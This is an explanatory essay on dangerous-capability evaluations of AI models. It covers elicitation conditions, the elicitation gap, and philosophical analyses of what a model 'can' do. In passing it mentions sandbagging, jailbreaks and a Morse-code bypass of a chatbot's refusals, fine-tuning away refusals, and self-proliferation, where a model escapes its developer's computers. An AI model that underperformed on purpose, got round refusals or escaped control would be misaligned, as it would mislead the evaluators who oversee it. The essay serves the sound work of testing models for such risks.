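# What "Can" Means in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: Capability Terms and Elicitation Conditions

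## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation test, and under what conditions?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network, helping a person make a hazardous substance, or acquiring money and computers on its own. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text and can also write code and operate other software. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, often before a model's release, and the results inform decisions about whether to release it and with what safeguards.

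Dangerous-capability evaluation took shape in 2023. Researchers already tested models for bias, untruthfulness and toxic language. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for harm on a much larger scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It listed nine kinds of dangerous capability, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation" (a model escaping its developer's computers and paying for its own upkeep). ARC Evals, the team now called METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. By December 2023, Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), had a section on dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by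 Phuong and colleagues for both the term "dangerous capability evaluation" and the idea of scoring a model by the milestones it reaches during a task.

### From threat model to decision

Evaluators choose what to test by working backwards from a harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts with the decision the test is meant to inform. In its running example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system, and worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure.

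The next step is to define the threat model, an account of who or what would cause the harm, with which means and by which steps. The official narrows the worry to insiders, developers who already work at the plants. This removes several capabilities from the list, because insiders can already program and know the target, so a model that helps with either adds little. They lack skill at "lateral movement", getting from one machine inside a network to other, more important ones. The evaluators then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Here it is the ability to generate code that moves through the network and does damage 10% of the time, and the evaluators can test that code against the security products the plants use. This threshold specifies a success rate and the defences to beat, but not how many attempts the insider gets or what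 software surrounds the model.

Testers can rarely run the dangerous activity itself. As Shah and colleagues explain, it would be unethical to watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so testers substitute something like a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Such a safe substitute is called a proxy task. Other proxy tasks include open questions that experts mark and practical work that the model does by itself. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a hard task with the model's help, and testers measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of success over a stated baseline, such as working with a search engine alone.

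The tasks are only part of the evaluation. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, Beth Barnes of METR said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while an evaluation is more like a protocol. In METR's (2024) example protocol for models that act autonomously, testers divide the tasks into a development set and a held-out test set. They use the development set for elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. They then run the test set, several times if necessary, because METR has found that results vary a good deal between identical runs. If a developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model falls below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, the developer must run more tests or treat the model as above it. Someone also reads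 the transcripts of failed runs in case a software bug caused the failure.

METR then turns the results into one number. It sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so that level $L$ holds tasks of $4^L$ to $4^{L+1}$ minutes. The testers average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get a total $L$, and convert that total to a "horizon" in hours, $H = 4^L/60$. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the five lowest levels, and on nothing harder, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

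Before comparing the score with a threshold, the developer adjusts it for what further elicitation or a larger training run might add. The last step is a decision, which in METR's protocol can be whether to possess the model's weights at all, use the model internally, deploy it, or build an improved version.

Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a real example of this stage. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, but its gains in cyber tasks were large enough that Google planned to test more often and speed up work on mitigations. On machine-learning research tasks, the model's average fell below the human baseline, but on two of them its best run beat the best solution written by a human expert. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro "can" match an expert at those two tasks therefore depends on whether it is judged by its average run or its best one.

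### The model and what surrounds it

Strictly speaking, the model is its trained weights, the numbers that training produces, which do nothing by themselves. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without such additions, but even a test without them needs a prompt and a limit on answer length. The elicitation conditions are everything in a test's set-up, other than the model and the task, that can change the result.

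In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden line of text, the flag. In the **prompt**, a tester can simply tell the model to find the flag, or can tell it to list the likely weaknesses and try each in turn. Testers can easily underrate this difference. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance.

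**Tools** matter because a model without a command line can describe an attack but cannot carry it out. Google gave its first Gemini models a command line for this kind of exercise. Whether to allow internet access is harder to decide. Phuong and colleagues tested without it for safety reasons. Gekker and colleagues object that real attackers are online, but concede that a connected model may just look up a published solution.

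A **scaffold**, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. In the exercise, the scaffold runs the model's command, returns the output and prompts the model for its next move, so one mistyped command doesn't end the attempt.

With **fine-tuning**, testers train the model further, for example on a few hundred solved exercises. Evaluators treat this as a condition of the test because anyone who steals or downloads the weights could do the same. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so one could fairly object that the testers now have a different model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) takes this objection further, arguing that when a handful of examples is enough to produce a behaviour, it is unclear whether the procedure revealed a capability or created one.

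The **inference budget** is the computation a model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens (pieces of words), attempts or money. An agent that needs two million tokens to finish a task fails if the run stops at two hundred thousand. METR's protocol sets the budget to at least twice the cost of human labour on the task.

The **number of attempts** affects both what counts as success and how much the test costs. If a model finds the flag in 10% of runs, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Extra attempts help an attacker only if failures do little to set the attacker back and someone can recognise the successful run. Success is easy to recognise when the model finds a flag, but may not be when it writes a recipe for a chemical.

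Another condition is whether the model has **safeguards**, such as training to refuse harmful requests or filters that block them. With safeguards on, the model may decline to attack the practice computer and score zero. Shah and colleagues want models tested without safeguards that suppress their capabilities, since someone with the weights can easily remove refusals by fine-tuning. Testing with safeguards on is still useful for learning what an ordinary customer can get from the product.

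The last condition is **human help**. If a specialist watching the run mentions an open connection that the model has overlooked, the hint invalidates the result of an autonomous-attack evaluation. Uplift trials, however, study this kind of collaboration between person and model.

These conditions also depend on who the threat model describes. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious actors vary in their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power.

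### Capability, propensity and the elicitation gap

A capability is something a model is able to do, and a propensity is how often the model does it. Shevlane and colleagues based their proposal on this distinction, with one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and another for a model's tendency to use them harmfully. If a chatbot refuses a thousand requests for bomb-making instructions, testers learn that it has a low propensity to answer requests worded that way, but they learn little about whether it could answer. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a system that consistently gave such instructions when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release.

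It is hard to test what a model can do separately from what it does, because behaviour is the only evidence of ability most testers have. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, refuses, gives up early, or deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's *autonomy evals guide* says its tasks are meant to avoid cases where the score depends heavily on a model's "disposition".

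Evaluators need a name for the shortfall that weak elicitation leaves. The elicitation gap is the difference between the result obtained and the best result obtainable within a stated set of conditions. If $r(c)$ is the model's result under conditions $c$, the testers used $c_0$, and $C$ is the stated set, then

$$\text{gap} = \max_{c \in C} r(c) - r(c_0).$$

The result depends on $C$. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) aims for the capabilities likely to be accessible with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", and its protocol includes a rough check of whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. Shah and colleagues take what a motivated bad actor would do as their standard, but acknowledge that some further improvement is always possible and that they know of no clear boundary. Testers can underestimate a model,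 but they will overestimate it if they mistake a real failure for a glitch and correct for it.

### One model, four set-ups

In this invented example, a developer tests a model on 20 capture-the-flag tasks, with a capability threshold at 10 solved. Only the set-up changes between tests. The weights stay the same, no filter is in place, and the model does not refuse.

| Set-up | What the testers provide | Tasks solved (of 20) |
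|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | A short prompt, one answer, no tools | 0 |
| Command line | A better prompt and a command line, one attempt | 3 |
| Agent | The same, plus a scaffold with memory and repeated steps | 9 |
| Well-funded agent | The same scaffold, ten times the tokens, ten attempts per task | 14 |

Whether the model can do these tasks depends on the elicitation conditions. A product manager who has seen the plain chat results says it can't, while a security officer who has seen the well-funded agent's results says it can and is over the threshold, and both have read their results correctly. The size of the elicitation gap also depends on which conditions are in the stated set. For the command-line result of 3 tasks, the gap is 6 tasks if the set stops at the agent and 11 if it includes the well-funded agent.

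The highest score so far, 14, does not settle what the model can do. Using the highest score is sensible for a safety test, since a thing done once can be done, but the testers could still raise it to 20 by fine-tuning the model on the solutions to these very tasks, or by having an expert dictate every command. The model would then contribute almost nothing. Anyone who rules out those set-ups is starting to specify which conditions are admissible, which the bare question left unstated. Treating the plain chat as "the model itself" doesn't avoid the problem, because a short prompt and a single answer are conditions too, and rather arbitrary ones.

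So the question as put is incomplete, like asking whether water boils at 90°C without giving the pressure. "The model solves 9 of these 20 tasks with this scaffold, this budget and one attempt each" is a complete claim that another laboratory can check. In ordinary speech, people often leave such details to context, and philosophers have long argued over how context supplies them. But a threshold that triggers costly safeguards needs more agreement about the details than context is likely to provide.

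This raises two questions. The first is which set-ups should count when a company policy or a law speaks of what a model "can" do. The second is what a result shows about set-ups nobody tried. In the example, nobody fine-tuned the model, and nobody could have used a scaffold that hadn't been written yet. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models long after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after deployment. That helps only once somebody has made the discovery. A developer whose model had scored 0 in all four set-ups would still have to decide, before release, how much weight to give those scores.

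## What does it mean to say that a model is able to do something?

A model that scores zero in four set-ups may still be able to do the tasks, depending on what "can't" rules out. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it means to say that a person can do something, mostly because they wanted to know whether anyone could have acted differently. Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt that work to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Most of the difficulties that arise for people also arise for models, so it helps to start with people.

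"Can" has more than one use. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts the philosopher J. L. Austin's 1956 distinction between having an ability, having an opportunity to use it, and having both. Suppose someone has tied Ben, an excellent swimmer, to a chair, and Ben watches a child drown. Ben can swim in the sense that he has the skill, but he can't swim now. Philosophers call the skill a general or generic ability. Ben lacks the specific ability, which is tied to a particular time and situation. A model behind its developer's content filter is in roughly the same position.

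### Succeeding if one tried

On the conditional analysis of ability, someone who would do a thing if they tried is able to do it. Its modern source is G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912), which took up an idea of David Hume's. Moore used "choose" where later versions use "try". Kittle explains that philosophers dropped "choose" partly because people do many things without first choosing to.

An example from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017), in *Agentive Modals*, shows the appeal. Susie, a small child who can barely reach the dartboard, announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her dart might land there, so she would be right if "can" only meant "it is possible that", but few people would agree that she is. Requiring success to be likely or normal doesn't help, because people are able to do things they almost certainly won't do. For example, a professor in the middle of a lecture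 is able to take off her shoes and walk out, as Mandelkern (2023) points out in *Chance, Ability, and Control*. The difference is that the professor would succeed if she tried, and nobody would say that of Susie.

Austin had a counterexample, though. A skilled golfer takes an easy shot and misses. He tried and didn't succeed, so the conditional is false, yet it still seems true that he was able to make the shot. (Anyone who runs the same model on the same task ten times and sees nine successes has met this case.)

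Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the opposite objection in the 1960s, that a person may be unable to do something even though they would do it if they tried. In Lehrer's example, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them and cannot bring himself to try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed. The conditional is therefore true, yet it still seems that Larry can't take one.

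Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by allowing the person to try something other than X itself. Someone can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that, if they tried it, they would do X. The golfer could have made the shot by aiming a little to the right of a certain tree to allow for a gust of wind. Larry has no such action, because taking a sweet isn't practically available to him. Roughly, an action is practically available if the person could reasonably settle on it as a way of doing X, which normally means knowing that it is one.

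Whether we call someone able to do something depends heavily on how much they have to know. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. Most people hesitate to say that she is able to win. But a bystander who knows that the seventh button wins can truly say that she is able to, since all she has to do is press it. Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading subjective and the second objective. The same two readings arise for a model that will perform a task only in response to one unusual prompt. On the objective reading, the model can do the task even though no user knows how to get it to.

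For generic abilities, they add that some such action must be available in a suitable proportion of normal situations. Kittle rejects both parts of the repair. Suppose Larry doesn't know about his phobia. He can then deliberate about the sweets and decide to take one, so taking one looks practically available, but he still can't try. Kittle's underlying objection is that the repair is circular. On most accounts of this type, trying to do something is acting under another description, so asking whether Larry can try raises the same question the analysis was supposed to answer. Mandelkern and colleagues say that they want to elucidate ability, not reduce it to anything simpler, but Kittle thinks this doesn't help. If the extra condition correctly explains being able to try, it already explains being able to act, and the conditional is unnecessary.

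Kittle also doubts that there are "normal situations" for most abilities. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack, but no single set of conditions brings out both abilities. An army officer who asks whether a bridge will hold a company marching in step is deliberately asking about abnormal conditions. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions help determine which conditions count.

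Romy Jaster's rival account replaces the single conditional with a rate of success. Someone is able to do X if they succeed in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. The golfer therefore counts as able despite one miss, and Susie doesn't count as able despite one lucky throw. Ability comes in degrees on this account because the share of successes does. Mandelkern mentions it alongside other views that set a threshold on the rate of success. Jaster's account suits model evaluation because testers already measure success rates over many runs, though they would still have to decide which situations are relevant and how large a share is enough.

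### Some set of conditions

Harding and Sharadin borrow from both the conditional analysis and the view that "can" expresses only a possibility. They take no position on whether models are agents, because people talk just as readily about what a lift or an enzyme is able to do.

They point out that any claim that a model can do something requires a way to generate test cases, which they call queries, and a rule for what counts as success. If the capability is adding two-digit numbers, one query is the pair (23, 34) and success is the answer 57. Someone has to put a query into words to make it an input, and many wordings would work. The wording is one of the "background conditions", their term for what evaluators call elicitation conditions.

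They then state what they take to be the working idea of most machine-learning researchers, and call it the orthodox analysis. For a model $M$ and a capability $\varphi$,

$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{there are conditions } B \text{ under which } M \text{ reliably succeeds at } \varphi.$$

They test this against three requirements that any definition should meet, which they call reliability, competence versus performance, and non-coincidence.

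Reliability means that more consistent success should count as stronger evidence of ability. Suppose a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing a perfect proof, or anything else a language model has ever written, but it would be silly to credit it with all those abilities. The orthodox analysis avoids doing so by requiring a model to succeed "reliably".

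The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what shows in behaviour on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a dim room or when distracted without losing the skill. Conditions also affect a model's performance. Even a change in how the software splits text into pieces can raise its score.

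*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses the trouble language models have had counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the failure is closer to bad eyesight than to an inability to count. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, because one wrong answer may also come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the reply.

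Researchers can sometimes measure how much of a model's failure on a task comes from errors in earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) distinguishes a model's "natural" capability on a task, its success rate unaided, from its "intrinsic" capability, its success rate when testers supply correct answers to the steps that the task depends on. For example, a model that gets the second step of a six-step computer attack wrong may never reach the last four, though it might do all four well if given a correct second step. The orthodox analysis can accommodate such cases, since a model that fails under one set of conditions may still succeed under another.

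Harding and Sharadin think the orthodox analysis fails on non-coincidence. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before with their labels. Or he might be separating worn vases from pristine ones in a collection where the worn ones all happen to be fakes. In both cases he succeeds reliably but can't detect forgeries.

They cite real equivalents. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Other researchers found that much of this success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they built examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. GPT-4 did well on a set of cause-and-effect problems that it had largely memorised. Each model reliably succeeded under some conditions, so the orthodox analysis credits both with the ability.

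### Adding 23 and 34

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to put the conditional back. They call the result the conditional analysis of model abilities, or CAMA:

$$M \text{ can } \varphi \iff \text{there are conditions } B \text{ under which, reliably, if } M \text{ tries to } \varphi, M \text{ succeeds.}$$

In the technical sense used here, a model "tries" to add when adding explains its output better than any alternative, such as repeating a remembered string or picking a number at random. The term implies nothing about will or desire.

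Harding and Sharadin derive a behavioural test from the idea that good explanations predict what would happen if things were different. An output counts as an attempt at $\varphi$ if it changes when the tester alters something that matters to $\varphi$ and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't.

They apply this to the question "What is 23 + 34?" and the answer 57. Changing 23 to 24 changes the sum, but rewording the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" doesn't. They compare the plain question with two prompts that begin with an instruction to ignore the question. The model first answers 57 in all three cases, and the table shows what one should then expect.

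| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After asking for "the sum of" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57", then the question | 57 | 57 | No, the answer ignores the numbers |
| "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60", then the question | Probably a different number | Probably a different number | No, the answer doesn't hold steady |

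The tester can check the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is just repeating the number in the instruction, changing 57 to another number should change the model's output, but changing the word "output" to "say" should not.

Rewording a question once is rarely enough to show that a model's answer is steady. If a model answers 57 by picking at random, with equal odds, from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it has a 1 in 11 chance of answering 57 again after one rewording, in which case the tester will mistake its answer for a steady one. The chance that it repeats 57 after all three of three rewordings is 1 in 1,331.

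The test also separates trying from succeeding. Suppose a model answers 56, sticks to 56 when the tester rewords the question, and answers 57 for 24 + 34. It is trying to add, and it is bad at it. (Or it is pretending to be, since deliberate underperformance of a consistent kind would look the same.)

Harding and Sharadin don't claim that the test always works. It can't separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves few irrelevant details to vary. And since behaviour never fully settles which explanation is best, they expect researchers will sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model. Still, the test gives laboratories a practical way to investigate what was a vague worry about parroting.

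They build it into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide how to test the capability and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out the next two steps under each.
3. Put each query into words and run it through the model.
4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, and throw away every output that fails it.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

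Discarding outputs can change a score a good deal. Imagine 200 queries about a restricted subject, of which the model refuses 80. It attempts 120 and gets 102 right. Its raw success rate is 51%, but when it tries it succeeds 85% of the time. Leaving lucky hits aside,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{try}),$$

which here is $0.6 \times 0.85 = 0.51$.

Harding and Sharadin use this split to distinguish the effects of various techniques. On their reading, prompting a model to reason in steps raises the second factor. Worked examples in the prompt raise the first, among other things, by making clear which task is wanted. Training on human preferences, the usual way of teaching a model to refuse, mostly lowers the first factor for harmful tasks and leaves the second unchanged, so the model keeps the capability but it is harder to elicit.

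This is probably the most useful part of the account for a safety tester, because a single success rate doesn't show whether the model refused or failed. But the success rate among attempts is unreliable when there are few attempts. If the model had tried on only 4 of the 200 queries and succeeded on all 4, that rate would be 100%. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against claiming an ability when the model tries only on a narrow range of queries.

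### Where the model ends

To say what a model is able to do, we first have to say what the model is. Harding and Sharadin choose the narrowest definition, on which a language model is the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. They treat the tokeniser that cuts text into pieces, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the prompt, the tools and the filters as background conditions.

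They admit that this is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may count as part of it, which would exclude the prompts and software, since testers vary those. But they also think it seems right to call the result a new model when the scaffolding is especially complex, such as when it chains many model calls together. They don't say how complex the scaffolding must be. So if a model crosses a danger threshold only inside an elaborate agent, its developer could argue that the agent is a different model.

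Fine-tuning changes the function itself, so on this view it always creates a new model. Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They treat the tuned model as evidence about the old one, which avoids the conclusion, suggested by a strict reading, that fine-tuning is useless for finding out what the old model could do. If the new model succeeds after very little computation compared with the original training, the old one probably had the ability already. The amount of computation needed might also measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

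This is a sensible answer to the complaint that fine-tuning may create the capability it claims to reveal. It treats the difference between revealing and creating a capability as a matter of degree. Harding and Sharadin leave to future work how much training it takes before the result is no longer evidence about the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Drawing the boundary this way also explains what a content filter does. Suppose a perfect filter catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The system of model and filter can't produce harmful outputs, but the model still can. In their terms, the model keeps the generic ability while lacking the "deployment-specific" one, and the filter masks the ability. Similarly, in the literature on human ability, a person keeps the generic ability to break a vase in thick, well-secured bubble wrap, although they can't break it as things stand.

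(The talk of masking comes from the "new dispositionalists", who hold that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems.)

To assess a deployment-specific ability, testers choose queries similar to those the model will receive in use and decide which conditions can vary in that deployment. In an ordinary web product, only the prompt might vary, because the developer controls everything else, including any filter on the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without that filter, so the generic ability is the relevant one in that case.

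Harding and Sharadin's view implies that giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair. Different models need different prompts, as Mary and Marty need different music, so the same prompt may hold one model back more than another. They would let each model have whatever conditions suit it best. To rule out prompts that contain the answer, they rely on the requirement that the model try, since a model that copies 57 out of its prompt isn't trying to add.

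### Abilities that do harm

The account was designed for cases like addition, where people admire a genuine ability and want to expose a fake one. Dangerous capabilities raise several problems for it.

A model might recite a working nerve agent synthesis memorised from its training data without being able to devise one. Under the non-coincidence requirement, the model lacks the general ability, even though the memorised recipe works just as well as one it had devised.

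Harding and Sharadin reply that a model that has memorised its answers can still have a deployment-specific ability, in an environment where it only meets questions it has seen. Kevin could keep a job at an auction house if he were only asked questions he had memorised. This seems right for a safety test, because a model that has memorised a particular recipe is in such an environment when an attacker asks for that recipe.

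Describing the capability more carefully also helps a great deal. Reciting a synthesis from memory doesn't count as *devising* one, but it may well pass the behavioural test for *stating* a working one, since the answer changes when the tester names a different substance and keeps the same content when the tester rewords the request. Whether the model recalled its answer still matters for judging how far the danger extends, because recall won't work for a substance that no document describes. But the fact that the model relied on recall isn't a reason to dismiss a danger already found.

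It is harder to say how reliable a model must be. A model that writes a working piece of attack code once in a thousand runs isn't reliable in any ordinary sense, but it may be reliable enough for an attacker who can run it thousands of times. Harding and Sharadin concede in a footnote that for some harmful capabilities a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern, so the threshold for reliability depends on the capability. Even a threshold low enough to include the attack-code model would exclude UNIFORM, a program that chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens, because it would produce a given 200-token text about once in $10^{1000}$ attempts, far more than any attacker could make.

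Mandelkern goes further and argues that even a fluke entails ability. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws and will throw at 3 pm. He thinks it is natural to say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it then. If ability required control over the outcome, or a decent success rate, that chance would be zero, because everyone knows she has neither.

To show that people are not just estimating the chance of a hit, Mandelkern supposes that there is only an even chance that she throws at all. The chance of a hit drops to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit the bullseye still seems to be 0.1%.

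These are one philosopher's intuitions, supported by what he calls informal polling, and many of his colleagues disagree. Anthony Kenny wrote that he could never remember how to spell "seize" and got it right half the time by guessing, which he didn't count as being able to spell it. Mandelkern would agree that Kenny lacked the general ability, just as Susie can't generally hit bullseyes even if she was able to on the throw that went in. This distinction between general ability and ability on a particular occasion is useful for describing harmful capabilities. "The model can write working attack code" may be false as a general description even when one of its runs has just done it, and one run can be enough to cause harm.

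A tester therefore needs to replace the philosophers' "reliably" with a specific success rate, chosen according to the harm in question. Machine-learning researchers often choose such a rate for other purposes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a model, given a fixed amount of computation, solves them at or above a chosen rate, practically never, or somewhere in between. Because the paper is about how models learn to reason, it concentrates on the two extremes and distinguishes stable success from "lucky guesses". The tasks in between are the most important ones for a safety tester to consider.

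Larry's case troubles Harding and Sharadin most. If training to refuse worked perfectly, no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech, and we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case, under CAMA, it has an ability that nothing could bring out.

Read literally, the formal definition has the even odder consequence that a model that refuses everything is able to do any task. If a model never tries under some set of conditions, then "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true under those conditions because there are no exceptions. In practice, the warning about narrow ranges of queries rules out this inference, because zero attempts provide no evidence of ability.

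Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem, but they are unsure that the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case, because their notion of trying is so thin. If it does, they would adopt the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires the model to have some practically available action that would lead to success if the model tried it. For a language model, they suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. A model that gives almost no probability to any such text then lacks the ability, which is the desired result.

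Kittle's charge of circularity seems to apply here only in part. In the human analysis, trying is itself an action, so the ability to try needs the same explanation as the ability to act. For Harding and Sharadin, trying is a pattern in how a model's outputs respond to changes, and a tester can observe how often it occurs under given conditions. But the tester observes it only under those conditions, and whether some other prompt would get the model to try is again a question about what the model can do. The perfect case is also not realistic so far, since Harding and Sharadin note that fine-tuning can undo refusals even when nobody intends it to.

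The phrase "there are conditions", which CAMA takes from the orthodox analysis, puts no limit on what those conditions can be. No number of failures can therefore refute an ability, because a single set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds is enough to establish it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible twenty-token prompts, even without varying the tools or the software.

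This is a little hard to see in the protocol. In the second step, the tester tries several sets of conditions. In the last step, the model counts as unable if it would succeed under *no* set of conditions, but failures under the several sets tried can't show that it would fail under all the others.

Harding and Sharadin don't answer this objection directly, but two parts of their account weaken it. The requirement that the model try excludes conditions that do the work for it, such as an expert who dictates every command. And a deployment-specific claim comes with a list of what may vary, so a tester can at least sample from the list. Accounts of human ability have limits too, set by practical availability for Mandelkern and colleagues and by the speaker's intentions for Kittle. Without such a limit, a tester can show that a model can do something dangerous but never that it can't.

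## Whose resources and methods should the definition of a capability assume?

The natural way to limit the conditions is to specify who is trying to elicit the capability. A teenager with a chat subscription, a ransomware gang and a government laboratory would get very different results from the same model. If a definition doesn't specify anyone, testers default to what their own team could elicit in the time it had. That may be more than the teenager could elicit but much less than the government laboratory could.

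A conditional capability claim makes the choice explicit. In full, it has this form:

> Model $M$, with access $A$, elicitation method $E$ costing at most $C$, human help $H$ and safeguards $G$, achieves outcome $X$ on tasks $D$ at a rate of at least $r$.

$M$ is a particular set of weights. Harding and Sharadin would call a fine-tuned copy a new model, but for safety tests it is better to count tuning as part of $E$, because evaluators usually want to know what someone could get out of the model that exists now.

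$A$ is what the model can use while it works, such as a command line, an internet connection or a bank account. $E$ is what people do to improve its performance: write prompts, build scaffolds, allow extra tokens or repeated attempts, and train it further. Which of these methods they can use depends on their access to the model. A customer of a chat product can usually change only the prompt, while someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model.

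$C$ is a limit on the money, staff time or computation the method may use. Whoever sets it should specify whether it covers discovering the method or only using it. Lizzie might have to press all hundred buttons to win the prize, but she needs to press only one after the bystander tells her which it is. Similarly, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) may take a skilled team months to find and then take no effort to copy.

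$H$ is the help that people give during the task, from none to an expert watching every step. $G$ is the set of safeguards in force, such as refusal training, filters and bans on suspicious accounts, and it is nearly empty for someone who has stolen the model's weights.

$X$ is the outcome, with a rule for recognising it, and $D$ is the set of tasks, usually proxy tasks, on which testers look for $X$. The success rate, $r$, can be for a single attempt or for the whole allowance of attempts, and whoever makes the claim should specify which.

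The invented model with four set-ups fits the form once its runs have prices. Suppose the agent costs \$5 a task. The claim for the agent is then that this model, with a command line, a scaffold costing \$100 to run over the whole set, no human help and no filter, finds the flag on 9 of 20 practice computers (45%) in one attempt each. The well-funded agent gets ten attempts at each task, with ten times the tokens per attempt, so it could cost 100 times as much. Its claim would therefore give a cost of up to \$500 a task, or \$10,000 for the set, and a rate of 70%.

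### Three readings of "can"

People who say that a model "can" do something may mean that it does so under the conditions of the test (the tested reading), under some conditions within a bounded set (the bounded reading), or under some conditions with no limit on what they are (the unlimited reading). The table applies these readings to the invented model, whose capability threshold is 10 tasks out of 20.

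| Reading of "can" | Can the model solve 10 of the 20 tasks? |
|---|---|
| Tested | No in plain chat (0), with a command line (3) or as an agent (9); yes as a well-funded agent (14) |
| Bounded, spending up to \$1,000 | Not settled |
| Bounded, spending up to \$20,000 | Yes |
| Unlimited | Yes |

The \$1,000 row is unsettled because nobody gave the ordinary agent ten attempts, which would have cost at most \$1,000. The agent needed only one more flag. A developer who answered "no" would be guessing, though its staff could have run the ten attempts in an afternoon.

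On the tested reading, each verdict is unlikely to be wrong but applies only to the conditions tested, so the tester can choose the verdict by choosing the conditions. A developer who doesn't want to pay for extra safeguards can stop testing after the agent and truthfully report a score of 9.

The unlimited reading has the opposite fault, because every model would meet a threshold based on it. Even a model that had scored 0 in all four set-ups would count as capable, since it could be trained on the solutions. Harding and Sharadin's requirement that the model try may not exclude this, because a model trained on the solutions may well be trying.

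So only the bounded reading is useful for a threshold. Choosing the bound is difficult, and there are at least two traditions for doing so.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, work backwards from an AI system's effects on the world to their causes. One important cause is the system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities its environment provides for influencing the world, such as internet access.

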